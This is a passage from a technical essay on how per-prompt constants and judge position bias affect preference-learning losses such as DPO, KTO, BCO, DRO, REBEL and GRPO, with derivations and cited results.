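$$P\Big(u_1,\dots,u_K \,\Big|\, \sum_j u_j = t\Big) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_j u_j r_j\big)}{\sum_{d} \exp\big(\sum_j d_j r_j\big)},$$

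where $d$ runs over every way of approving exactly $t$ responses. For the three responses with rewards 1.10, 0 and −1.10, a single approval goes to the best one 69% of the time, to the middle one 23% and to the worst 8%, whatever the constant. Joint estimation overstated these margins by 59%, but the conditional estimate converges to the true ones.

The sum has 6 terms when $K = 4$ and $t = 2$, and 184,756 when $K = 20$ and $t = 10$. Charbonneau recommends applying the two-response formula to every pair with different ratings, which is easier. Each pair's conditional probability is still correct, so the estimate stays consistent. But pairs from the same prompt share ratings, so standard errors that treat them as independent will be wrong.

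### The same cancellation in DPO

The conditional loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the approved response as the chosen one. An annotator who has to pick one of two responses approves exactly one. If an annotator instead rated the two responses independently, up or down, and started again whenever the ratings matched, the final choices would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The pairwise loss is therefore already a conditional likelihood, and a reward model trained on comparisons needs no prompt constants.

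Exponentiating the rewards in DPO turns the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ into a common factor $Z(x)^\beta$, which cancels just as $e^{\alpha_x}$ did. Adding a free constant for each prompt to the rewards in the DPO loss would therefore leave the loss unchanged at every $\theta$. Noise-contrastive estimation, a way of fitting models whose probabilities are hard to normalize, has a ranking form in which the normalizing constant cancels and a binary form in which the analyst has to estimate it.

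The constant cancels only if it is the same for both responses. If one user rates both, that user's generosity also cancels. If a different user rates each response, the difference in their generosity stays in the margin.

### A general rule for which effects cancel

Dano and colleagues give a rule that covers such cases. Suppose there are $T$ binary labels, and label $t$ is positive with log-odds $s_t + w_t \cdot A$. Here $s_t$ depends on the shared parameters, $A$ is a list of unknown effects, and $w_t$ is a list of known numbers specifying how strongly each effect enters label $t$. A sequence of labels $u = (u_1, \dots, u_T)$, each 0 or 1, has probability

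$$P(u) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t u_t s_t + A\cdot\sum_t u_t w_t\big)}{\prod_t \big(1+\exp(s_t + w_t\cdot A)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every sequence. The effects therefore cancel from the ratio of two probabilities, $P(u)/P(u')$, whenever $\sum_t u_t w_t = \sum_t u'_t w_t$. Let $v = u - u'$ be the difference between the two sequences. Its entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the condition becomes $\sum_t v_t w_t = 0$, which means that $v$ is orthogonal to the design of the effects. Any nonzero $v$ of this kind gives a comparison that is free of the effects, in which

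$$P(u \mid u \text{ or } u') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t v_t s_t\Big).$$

The shared parameters are then identified, whatever the distribution of the effects, if $\sum_t v_t s_t$ varies enough across the data to distinguish different parameter values. For two responses with the same prompt constant, $v = (1, -1)$.

In a linear model the entries of $v$ can be any numbers, but two binary labels can only differ by -1, 0 or 1, which can increase the number of ratings needed. Dano and colleagues consider units that each have their own constant and time trend, $A_1 + tA_2$. A user who becomes steadily more generous over a conversation would fit this description. With numerical scores, three turns are enough, because adding the first and third scores and subtracting twice the second removes both effects. Binary labels rule out those weights, $(1, -2, 1)$, and with three thumbs ratings the shared parameters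 are generally not identified. Four ratings are enough, with $v = (1, -1, -1, 1)$. This compares users who rated the four turns up, down, down, up with users who gave the opposite ratings, and the first pattern has conditional probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - r_3 + r_4)$. More flexible trends need many more labels. With a separate sixth-degree polynomial in time for each unit, the shortest usable sequence has 31 periods.

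The same $v$ handles the case in which different users rate different responses. Suppose users $a$ and $b$ each rate one response to prompt 1 and one to prompt 2, and every user and every prompt has its own constant. Charbonneau's method conditions twice. Conditioning on each user having approved exactly one response removes the users' constants and leaves another logistic model, in which a second conditioning step removes the prompts' constants. What remains is the probability that $a$ approved only on prompt 1 and $b$ only on prompt 2, rather than the reverse:

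$$\sigma\big((r_{a1} - r_{b1}) - (r_{a2} - r_{b2})\big).$$

This uses less of the data. If every rating were a coin flip, half of all pairs of ratings would be informative, but only one in eight of these blocks of four would be. Charbonneau modelled trade between 158 countries in 1986 with a constant for each exporter and each importer. Conditional estimation gave a smaller effect of distance on the chance of trading than joint estimation did, and the difference was statistically significant.

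A free offset $\delta_i$ for each comparison does not satisfy the rule. With one label per comparison, the only $v$ that cancels the offset is zero. With two labels on the same comparison, $v = (1,-1)$ cancels the offset but also the margin, because both labels have log-odds $\Delta_i + \delta_i$. Extra labels help only if the margin's contribution changes between labels while the offset stays the same, which can be done by swapping the order of the two responses.

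### A position bias for every comparison

Language model judges often favor the response in a particular position. *DIAL*, a 2026 paper by Cai, Fan and colleagues, models this by adding a bias $b$ to the log-odds of the response shown first. Each judge has a single bias, which can be estimated from many comparisons. Suppose instead that each comparison $i$ has its own bias $b_i$, which might depend on the length or topic of the responses, and that we show the judge each pair in both orders.

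Response $y_1$ then wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta + b)$ when shown first and $\sigma(\Delta - b)$ when shown second. If the two verdicts are independent, the ratio of the probability that $y_1$ wins twice to the probability that $y_2$ wins twice is

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta+b)\,\sigma(\Delta-b)}{\sigma(-\Delta-b)\,\sigma(-\Delta+b)} = e^{\Delta+b}\,e^{\Delta-b} = e^{2\Delta}.$$

Keeping only the pairs in which the same response wins twice therefore removes the bias, but it also changes the probability that the winner is $y_1$ to $\sigma(2\Delta)$. The standard loss assumes $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the margin estimated from the filtered pairs converges to twice the true margin. A true preference of 75% is then estimated as 90%, and DPO trains the policy as if $\beta$ were half its set value. The correct conditional loss is $-\log\sigma(2\Delta_\theta)$, which in DPO means doubling $\beta$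 in the loss for the filtered pairs.

Joint estimation gives the same wrong answer. When $y_1$ wins twice, the log-likelihood $\log\sigma(\Delta+b) + \log\sigma(\Delta-b)$ is highest at $b = 0$, where it equals $2\log\sigma(\Delta)$. When the verdict follows the position instead, the fit to both verdicts becomes perfect at any margin as the bias grows without limit, so the pair has no influence. The profiled loss is thus twice the standard loss on the pairs whose two verdicts agree, which makes fitting a free position bias to every comparison equivalent to keeping only those pairs and training as usual.

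The doubling occurs with or without bias. With $b = 0$ and a true preference of 75%, the filter keeps 62.5% of pairs, and $y_1$ wins 90% of those. With $b = 2$ it keeps only 31%, and $y_1$ still wins 90%. Similarly, if $m$ independent annotators have no position bias, keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree changes the probability to $\sigma(m\Delta)$, so with three annotators a 75% preference becomes 96%.

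Averaging the probabilities from the two orders has the opposite effect. Cai and colleagues prove that it pulls the preference toward 50% whenever there is a bias, while averaging the two log-odds recovers $\Delta$ exactly. Keeping every pair and settling disagreements by a coin flip has the same limit as averaging the probabilities. The table gives the limits for independent verdicts.

| Treatment of the two verdicts | Estimated preference, no bias | Estimated preference, $b = 2$ |
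|---|---|---|
| True preference | 75% | 75% |
| Keep agreeing pairs, standard loss | 90% | 90% |
| Keep agreeing pairs, loss with $2\Delta_\theta$ | 75% | 75% |
| Average the probabilities, or settle disagreements at random | 75% | 62% |
| Average the log-odds | 75% | 75% |

Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, since a single verdict has infinite log-odds. Cai and colleagues avoid this requirement by fitting the scores and biases together. With one bias per judge, the scores and biases are both identified if the comparisons connect all the items and at least one pair appears in both orders.

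Independence between the two verdicts is a strong assumption, because a language model judge may make the same error on a pair in both orders. In the extreme case, a single logistic error $\varepsilon$ applies to both verdicts, and $y_1$ wins twice only if $\Delta + \varepsilon$ exceeds the size of the bias. The odds among agreeing pairs are then $\sigma(\Delta - |b|)/\sigma(-\Delta - |b|)$, which still depend on $b$, so filtering does not completely remove the bias. With no bias, the verdicts always agree and the filter changes nothing. A true preference of 75% becomes 83% at $b = 1$ and 87% at $b = 2$, and approaches 90% as the bias grows. Filtering therefore multiplies the margin by a factor between one and two. Developers can check for shared errors by asking the judge about the same pair several times in the same order. If the answers never vary, the independent model does not apply.

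### What judge pipelines do with disagreements

Both treatments are common. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language model judges, reports that developers widely use order-swapping when they generate preference data. It traces the practice to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where GPT-4 was the only judge tested that gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases. The survey describes treating an inconsistent pair as a tie. Dropping the ties before training applies the filter, while giving each response half the credit is equivalent to averaging the probabilities.

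NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the filter. In early rounds, a judge compared each pair in both orders, and the team kept only pairs with consistent verdicts. The team used a reward model in later rounds because it was more accurate, scoring 0.87 on RewardBench's hard chat comparisons while the judge scored 0.54. The team also tuned $\beta$ over a tenfold range, which could have hidden a uniform doubling of the margins.

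A more recent example is *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), which used a judge to make a small model's writing sound more natural. The judge's two verdicts agreed on 307 of 382 pairs, and the winners and losers of those pairs became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the two verdicts were independent, training aimed at the policy that is optimal for $\beta = 0.05$. The tuned model had a win rate of 0.83 on held-out prompts after the first round. But we can't tell from a win rate whether the margins are too large, because doubling them doesn't change the ranking of responses.

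By contrast, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI feedback, averages the judge's preference distributions from the two orders. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) averages the judge's scores to produce a training reward. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) settles disagreements at random, but it uses the verdicts to pick the best of several answers rather than to train a model. Cai and colleagues show that averaging never changes which response is ahead, so the shrinkage matters less there than it would in DPO.

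The filter can discard a large share of the data. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least. Random errors also cause reversals, so these rates do not measure position bias directly. An unbiased judge with independent errors that favored one summary in every pair with 86% probability would also reverse itself 24% of the time. The expected reversal rate for such a judge cannot exceed 50%, whatever the probability, so the 53% rate points to a bias.

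If a dataset mixes filtered judge verdicts with single human labels, the inflation affects only the filtered pairs, so no single value of $\beta$ can undo it. Using $2\Delta_\theta$ in the loss for those pairs alone would correct the inflation if the verdicts are independent.

### What the cancellation costs

Conditioning discards every prompt on which the two ratings match. In the earlier example, with a true preference of 75% and even odds of approval for the worse response, half of all prompts were discarded. If users are much more generous, so that the log-odds $a$ of approving the worse response are 3, the share rises to about 94%. Assuming a distribution for the constants would let an analyst use the remaining prompts. Dano and colleagues caution that such models usually treat the constants as independent of the explanatory variables, which is often implausible. That assumption would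 be wrong here if, for example, users were most generous on easy prompts, where the responses also differ least.

Conditioning also loses the absolute level of the reward. Two excellent responses and two terrible ones produce the same comparison data if the difference in reward within each pair is the same. The optimal policy does not depend on the level, but other uses of a reward do. For example, the Nemotron team discarded synthetic dialogues whose reward fell below a threshold. Comparisons alone are not enough to justify such a rule or to predict how often users will approve of a response.

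The missing level can affect DPO training as well. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even when both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. The Nemotron team observed this even when the chosen responses were good, and added a supervised loss on the chosen responses to counter it. In principle, the level is fixed because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. But annotators label only a few of the possible responses to a prompt, and the comparison data do not directly determine how much probability should move to the rest.

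A further limitation is that separate ratings yield a usable comparison only if the noise is logistic. Let $F$ be the curve that turns log-odds, or their equivalent, into a probability of approval, and let $G = F/(1-F)$ be the corresponding odds. The ratio of the probabilities of the two split outcomes is

$$\frac{F(a+\Delta)\,\big(1-F(a)\big)}{F(a)\,\big(1-F(a+\Delta)\big)} = \frac{G(a+\Delta)}{G(a)}.$$

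When exactly one of the two responses is approved, the probability that it is the better one can depend on the constant $a$ as well as the margin. It is the same for every $a$ at each margin only if $G$ is an exponential function, which makes $F$ logistic. If $F$ is the normal curve and the margin is 1, the probability is 83% when $a = -0.5$ and 95% when $a = 2$. The share across all prompts then depends on how the constants are distributed.

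With two observations per unit, no other method can succeed in general where this one fails. Chamberlain (2010) published the proof, first circulated in 1992, in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*. Johnson (2004) shows in *Identification in Discrete Choice Models with Fixed Effects* that, under fairly general assumptions, the shared parameters are identified only if the outcome probabilities satisfy the same linear equation for every value of the constant. For logistic ratings, the equation is $P(\text{only } y_1) = e^{\Delta}\,P(\text{only } y_2)$.

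The requirement is somewhat weaker when each prompt has three or more ratings. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier (2020), in *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models with Three or More Periods*, show that Chamberlain's result does not extend to that case. With $T$ observations per unit, they allow $G$ to be a sum of up to $T-1$ exponentials with known exponents and unknown weights. They replace the conditional likelihood with a function whose average is zero at the true parameters, whatever the constants. If the explanatory variables are continuous and vary enough, this condition determines the ratios between coefficients and leaves only a few possible values for their overall scale.

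A direct comparison removes a prompt constant under any noise curve, provided the choice depends only on the difference in reward, $\Delta$, although assuming the wrong curve will still distort the margins. Removing a position bias $b$ that varies between comparisons requires logistic noise, because the odds among agreeing pairs are $G(\Delta+b)\,G(\Delta-b)$ for any symmetric noise, where $G$ gives the odds of a single choice, and in general this product depends on $b$.

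Finally, the log-odds of the preferences must be differences between scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express this as a condition on triangles. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly when

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

for essentially all triples of responses to a prompt. If annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$ by 75% each, they must prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ by 90%. A preference of 75% on that third pair would violate the condition, even though the ranking is perfectly consistent. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot remove the resulting error, because no assignment of scores fits all three pairs.

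How developers process labels can introduce such violations. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging a judge's probabilities over the two orders of the responses generally produces preferences that no set of scores can match. With a position bias of 2, true preferences of 75%, 75% and 90% become 62%, 62% and 77%, but scores that match the first two would give 73% for the third. If the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent, keeping only the pairs where they agree doubles the score differences, so a Bradley-Terry model can still fit the result.

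## Losses that have to estimate a constant for each prompt

A loss that scores each response on its own has no second response to cancel the prompt constant. Developers want such losses because users leave far more single ratings than comparisons. Developers can fix the constant at one value for all prompts, learn it from the data, or change the reward so that they know the constant in advance. Researchers who trained word-prediction models by noise-contrastive estimation met the same problem in the early 2010s, and their work led to the clearest theorem on how the constant affects the shared parameters.

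### Ranking and binary noise-contrastive estimation

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, study models of the form $p_\theta(y \mid x) = e^{s_\theta(x,y)}/Z_\theta(x)$, where $x$ might be the preceding words and $y$ the next word. Computing $Z_\theta(x)$ requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. To avoid the sum, noise-contrastive estimation mixes each real word $y_0$ with $m$ noise words $y_1, \dots, y_m$ from a known distribution $q$, and trains the model to tell them apart. Let $\bar s = s_\theta - \log q$. The ranking form of the loss picks the real word out of the set:

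$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\sum \log \frac{e^{\bar s(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{m} e^{\bar s(x,y_k)}}.$$

The binary form judges each word separately, with a constant $c$ in place of the log normalizer:

$$L_{\text{bin}} = -\sum \Big[\log \sigma\big(\bar s(x,y_0) - c - \log m\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \sigma\big(-\bar s(x,y_k) + c + \log m\big)\Big].$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that word $k$ is the real one in its set is proportional to $p(y_k \mid x)/q(y_k)$. Every word in the set shares the factor $1/Z(x)$, which cancels, so the ranking loss uses the right probabilities without an estimate of $Z(x)$. The binary loss uses the probability that a single word is real, which is $p/(p + mq)$, or $\sigma(\bar s - \log Z(x) - \log m)$. This probability still depends on $Z(x)$, so the binary loss is correct only if $c = \log Z(x)$ for every context.

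Ma and Collins distinguish two assumptions. The weaker one is that some $\theta^*$ gives the true distribution after normalization. The stronger one adds that the model is self-normalized, meaning that $Z(x)$ is the same for every context at $\theta^*$. They prove that the ranking estimate is consistent under the weaker assumption for any $m \geq 1$, while the binary estimate needs the stronger one. As the data grow, the ranking loss approaches an average cross-entropy between the true and modeled probabilities of each word in a set being the real one. It is lowest when these probabilities match, as they do at $\theta^*$. Any other minimizer must also match the true probabilities on every possible set of words, so its scores can differ from those of $\theta^*$ only by a function of $x$, which normalization removes.

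The binary form fails in a small example with two contexts and two labels. The true odds of the first label against the second are 1 to 3 in the first context and 1 to 1 in the second, and the normalizers are 4 and 6. With a single $c$ shared by both contexts, the binary estimate of the odds in the first context converges to 3 to 7, which gives the first label a probability of 30% instead of 25%.

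Self-normalization imposes one equation per context on a model that may have far fewer parameters than contexts. The alternative is to give each context its own constant $c_x$. Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, first did this with a table of constants indexed by context. They then set every $c_x$ to zero and found no loss of performance, which they attributed to the model having enough free parameters to normalize itself approximately. According to *A Batch Noise Contrastive Estimation Approach for Training Large Vocabulary Language Models* (2017), later models also used a fixed constant, such as $Z = 1$ or $Z = e^9$.

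The theorems assume a finite set of contexts, so each context recurs without limit as the data grow, and the estimate of each $c_x$ can converge to its true value. Prompts in preference data rarely recur. Suppose every context appears once, with one noise word. Each context then supplies one positive and one negative label, like a prompt with one thumbs up and one thumbs down, and differences in $\bar s$ converge to twice their true values. With uniform noise, the estimated distribution converges to one proportional to $p(y \mid x)^2$. The ranking loss for the same data is $-\log\sigma(\bar s_0 - \bar s_1)$, and it does not have this bias.

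Ma and Collins measured the error from estimating the extra constants in simulations with 16,000 observations, 100 labels and 32 noise samples per observation. As they raised the number of contexts from 100 to 400, the binary estimate with a constant for each context moved further from the true distribution, while the ranking and maximum-likelihood estimates did not get worse. Leaving the constants out was even less accurate, with a KL divergence of 0.19 at 100 contexts and 0.26 at 400. Each context had at least 40 real observations on average, so these simulations do not test the case of one observation per context.

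On real text, the largest of three recurrent networks reached a perplexity of 75.9 under the binary loss and 77.5 under the ranking loss, both with 1,600 noise samples, and 78.4 under maximum likelihood (lower is better). Ma and Collins infer that the network was flexible enough to normalize itself. When they added a penalty that pushed $Z(x)$ toward 1, perplexity fell to 75.0 under the ranking loss and barely changed under the binary loss.

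Unlike these unnormalized networks, which can add any function of $x$ to their scores, a fine-tuned policy has probabilities that must sum to one. It can therefore raise the implicit rewards of all the labelled responses to a prompt only by taking probability from the unlabelled ones. This is usually possible because any particular long response has a tiny probability, which leaves most of the probability on unlabelled responses. A loss with the wrong constant may therefore still fit its labels, but the error in the constant will make the policy favor or avoid the labelled responses as a group.

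### One reference point for all prompts

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Let $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ be the implicit reward. When both classes have equal weight, the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) \text{ if desirable}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) \text{ if undesirable}.$$

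In principle, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on that prompt. The loss therefore compares each response's implicit reward with $\beta z_0$, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Estimating $z_0$ would require sampling from the policy, which is slow, so KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log ratios, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result as $z_0$ for the whole batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. Removing $z_0$ lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and from 52.6% to 49.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark.

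Even the correct reference point for every prompt would not make KTO a consistent estimator of margins. If users approve of a response with probability $p$, and $u = \hat r_\theta - \beta z_0$, the expected loss is

$$p\,\sigma(-u) + (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p + (1-2p)\,\sigma(u).$$

For any $p$ above one half, this keeps falling as $u$ grows. With the reference point held fixed, the loss pushes a response that 60% of users like in the same direction as one that 90% like, with no finite target for either. Using $-\log\sigma$ instead would give each response a finite target, at the log-odds of approval. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. They suggest that KTO benefits from ignoring examples that are hard to fit, many of which may be mislabelled. So a loss can do well on benchmarks without estimating the reward consistently.

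Binary classifier optimization (BCO) does use the logarithm. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the inequality

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) < -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \delta) - \log\sigma(\delta - \hat r_l),$$

which holds for any shift $\delta$. The left side is the DPO loss for a pair, and the right side scores the two responses separately. They prove that the gap is smallest when $\delta$ is the midpoint of $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$.

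This midpoint is also the best-fitting constant for a prompt with one approval and one disapproval, so choosing the tightest bound for every pair would double the margins. BCO avoids this by using a single $\delta$, a moving average of the midpoint between the mean implicit rewards of approved and disapproved responses.

If prompts do differ, fitting a single shift causes the opposite error and underestimates the margin. Suppose the log-odds of approval are $r + \alpha_x$, with $\alpha_x = 2$ on half the prompts and $-2$ on the other half, and two responses have rewards of 0.55 and −0.55. The true margin is 1.10, which means the better response is preferred 75% of the time. Averaged over prompts, users approve of the better response 56% of the time and the worse one 44%. A model with one constant, and the same implicit rewards on both kinds of prompt, estimates a margin of 0.47, or a preference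 of 62%. Fitting a free constant for each prompt would give 90%.

A second component of BCO largely corrects this shrinkage, although Jung and colleagues introduce it because approved responses may come mostly from one kind of prompt, such as writing, and disapproved ones from another, such as coding. They train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its response was approved, and multiply the loss on each disapproved response by the predicted odds of approval, $O(x)$. This changes the log-odds that the loss fits from $r + \alpha_x$ to $r + \alpha_x - \log O(x)$. The adjustment is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it does not change the margin between them, but it removes most of the difference between prompts. In the example, correct values of $O(x)$ reduce the constants from ±2 to about ±0.11, and the estimated margin rises from 0.47 to 1.08. The correction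 works only to the extent that the classifier can predict approval from the text of the prompt.

Jung and colleagues tested the shift and the weights on a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on simulated thumbs-up data. The model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.18% with neither, 13.75% with the shift alone, 14.84% with the weights alone and 16.16% with both. They also found that KTO did much worse than DPO on the HH-RLHF data, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO as good as DPO or better at every model size. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used the same rate for all methods, but Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's.

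### A free constant under squared loss

With numerical scores, developers can use a squared loss, and a free constant for each prompt then does no harm as long as each prompt has at least two scored responses. Suppose the score of response $j$ to prompt $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = \hat r_{\theta_0}(x_i, y_{ij}) + V_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and the noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is independent across responses, with mean zero and variance $v$ whatever the responses are. For a given $\theta$, the value of $V_i$ that minimizes $\sum_j (r_{ij} - V_i - \hat r_{ij})^2$ is the prompt's average of $r_{ij} - \hat r_{ij}$. Substituting it gives the profiled loss

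$$\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Big[(r_{ij} - \bar r_i) - (\hat r_{ij} - \bar{\hat r}_i)\Big]^2,$$

where bars denote averages over the prompt's $K$ responses. Fitting a free constant is thus the same as subtracting the prompt's mean from both the scores and the implicit rewards.

To find the limit, let $d_{ij} = \hat r_{\theta_0}(x_i,y_{ij}) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{ij})$ be the error in the implicit reward. The expected contribution of prompt $i$ is

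$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} (d_{ij} - \bar d_i)^2 + (K-1)\,v.$$

Estimating the constant lowers the noise term from $Kv$ to $(K-1)v$, which is the bias that Neyman and Scott found in the variance estimate. The noise term does not depend on $\theta$, and the first term is zero when every margin is right and positive otherwise, so the estimated margins converge to the true ones. If the implicit reward is linear in $\theta$, this is the farm regression with prompts in place of farms. The argument also covers a nonlinear policy under the usual regularity conditions, provided the policy can represent the true margins. In the thumbs-up model, the constant is inside the logistic function, and the error from estimating it depends on the margin.

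With $K = 2$, a prompt's contribution to the profiled loss is $\frac12\big[(r_{i1} - r_{i2}) - (\hat r_{i1} - \hat r_{i2})\big]^2$. With $K = 1$, the best constant is $V_i = r_i - \hat r_i$, which makes the loss zero at every $\theta$, so the data do not identify $\theta$. Gradient descent would still change the policy, because it adjusts both the constant and the implicit reward to close the gap between $r_i$ and $\hat r_i + V_i$. If the implicit reward closes the gap at rate $a$ and the constant at rate $b$, the change in the implicit reward closes a share $a/(a+b)$ of the initial gap, so the learning rates would determine how much of the score the policy learns.

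### A value network in place of free constants

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), from Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, replaces the free constants with a second neural network, $V_\varphi(x)$, and trains the two networks together on the loss

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \big(r_i - V_\varphi(x_i) - \hat r_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)^2.$$

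Richemond and colleagues' loss is designed for data with one scored response per prompt. They prove that the expected loss has a unique minimum, at the optimal policy and $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$, if the data can include every response that the reference model can produce. The proof uses all the responses to each prompt, whose probabilities must sum to one, so it does not apply to a growing number of prompts with one response each. They also derive the profiled loss, which is half the variance of $r - \hat r_\theta$ within each prompt, and note that this variance cannot be estimated from a single response.

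The weights $\varphi$ are shared across prompts, so they are not incidental parameters, and $\theta$ can be identified even with $K = 1$. But the method assumes that the constant can be predicted from the prompt's text. Suppose users score easy questions generously, easy questions get short answers, and $V_\varphi$ underestimates the constant for some of these questions. The policy will then favor short answers too much, and training on more prompts of the same kind will not correct this. The opposite problem arises if $V_\varphi$ is large enough to memorize its training prompts, because it can then fit each score exactly and behave like a set of free constants.

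Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong $V$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the responses, $\pi_V$ the policy trained with a fixed $V$, and $V^{\pi_V}$ the best value function for that policy. For every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \leq \frac{2}{\beta}\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\Big)\right|.$$

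The bound is zero if the trained policy matches the distribution that produced the data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so subtracting a baseline such as $V(x)$ from the reward reduces variance without adding bias. When the responses come from another source, an incorrect $V$ biases the policy.

A PaLM 2 judge preferred DRO's responses to KTO's 63.4% of the time for a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one, even though the regularization strength was tuned for KTO and not for DRO. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the value network, because DRO used the numerical scores while KTO used only whether each score was above its batch's average. A better test compares DRO with a version that uses a single value for each batch. The full version won 76.6% of comparisons with the supervised model, and the single-value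 version won 72.1%. The full version won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two.

These experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt, so they provide little evidence about the case $K = 1$, for which DRO was designed. Increasing the value network's learning rate fifty-fold raised the win rate over the supervised model only from 76.8% to 79.1%. If $V_\varphi$ had been absorbing the scores as free constants do when $K = 1$, a faster value network should have left less for the policy to learn.

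### Differences and group means

If a reward model can score any response, developers can generate a second response to each prompt and avoid estimating the constant. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, begin with the same squared loss, observe that it contains $Z(x)$, and take the difference between two responses $y$ and $y'$ to remove it:

$$\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\Big)\Big]^2.$$

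The reference $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round of training. REBEL's loss is the profiled loss for $K = 2$, apart from a factor of one half, so it gives the same $\theta$ as fitting a free constant for every prompt. Gao and colleagues note that a perfect fit leaves an unknown function $c(x)$ in the implicit reward. If the fit holds for every response, normalization determines $c(x)$. With two responses per prompt, the data determine only the margin between them.

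The same idea extends to larger groups. For errors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the sum of squared differences over all pairs equals $K$ times the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so comparing every pair is equivalent to subtracting the group mean. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) starts from a squared loss over the $K$ responses to a prompt and shows that one gradient step on it is a group-relative policy update. The calculation is short if the policy still equals the reference. All implicit rewards are then zero, and the downhill direction of the profiled loss is proportional to

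$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x).$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses this group mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes GRPO as sampling a group of responses to each question and giving response $j$ the advantage $(r_j - \bar r)/\text{std}(r)$. If every response in a group gets the same reward, the group's rewards contribute nothing to the gradient, even if every answer is wrong. In thumbs-up data, prompts whose responses all have the same rating drop out of the conditional likelihood in the same way. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own scale in addition to its own constant.

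In GRPO the responses come from the current policy or a recent version of it, so subtracting the group mean mainly reduces variance. But $\bar r$ includes the response's own reward, so when the current policy generates the group, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the subtraction multiplies the expected reward gradient by $(K-1)/K$. The KL penalty does not shrink with it, so $\beta$ acts as if it were $K/(K-1)$ times as large, which is 14% larger for groups of eight and twice as large for groups of two. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference model than intended, whereas free constants in the thumbs-up loss move it too far away. REBEL's squared loss has neither effect, because it subtracts the mean from the implicit rewards as well as the scores.

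*Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) instead removes the constant with a softmax. It converts the rewards of a group into target probabilities that sum to one, and trains the policy's probabilities, normalized over the same group, to match them. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the targets unchanged, so any constant for the prompt cancels, as in ranking noise-contrastive estimation.

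### A reward whose constant is known

The constant $Z(x)$ depends only on how the rewards of the reference model's responses are distributed, since $Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$. In principle one could estimate it from samples. But rare responses with high rewards dominate the average, and Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$ it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile, which is the probability that a response from the reference model scores no higher:

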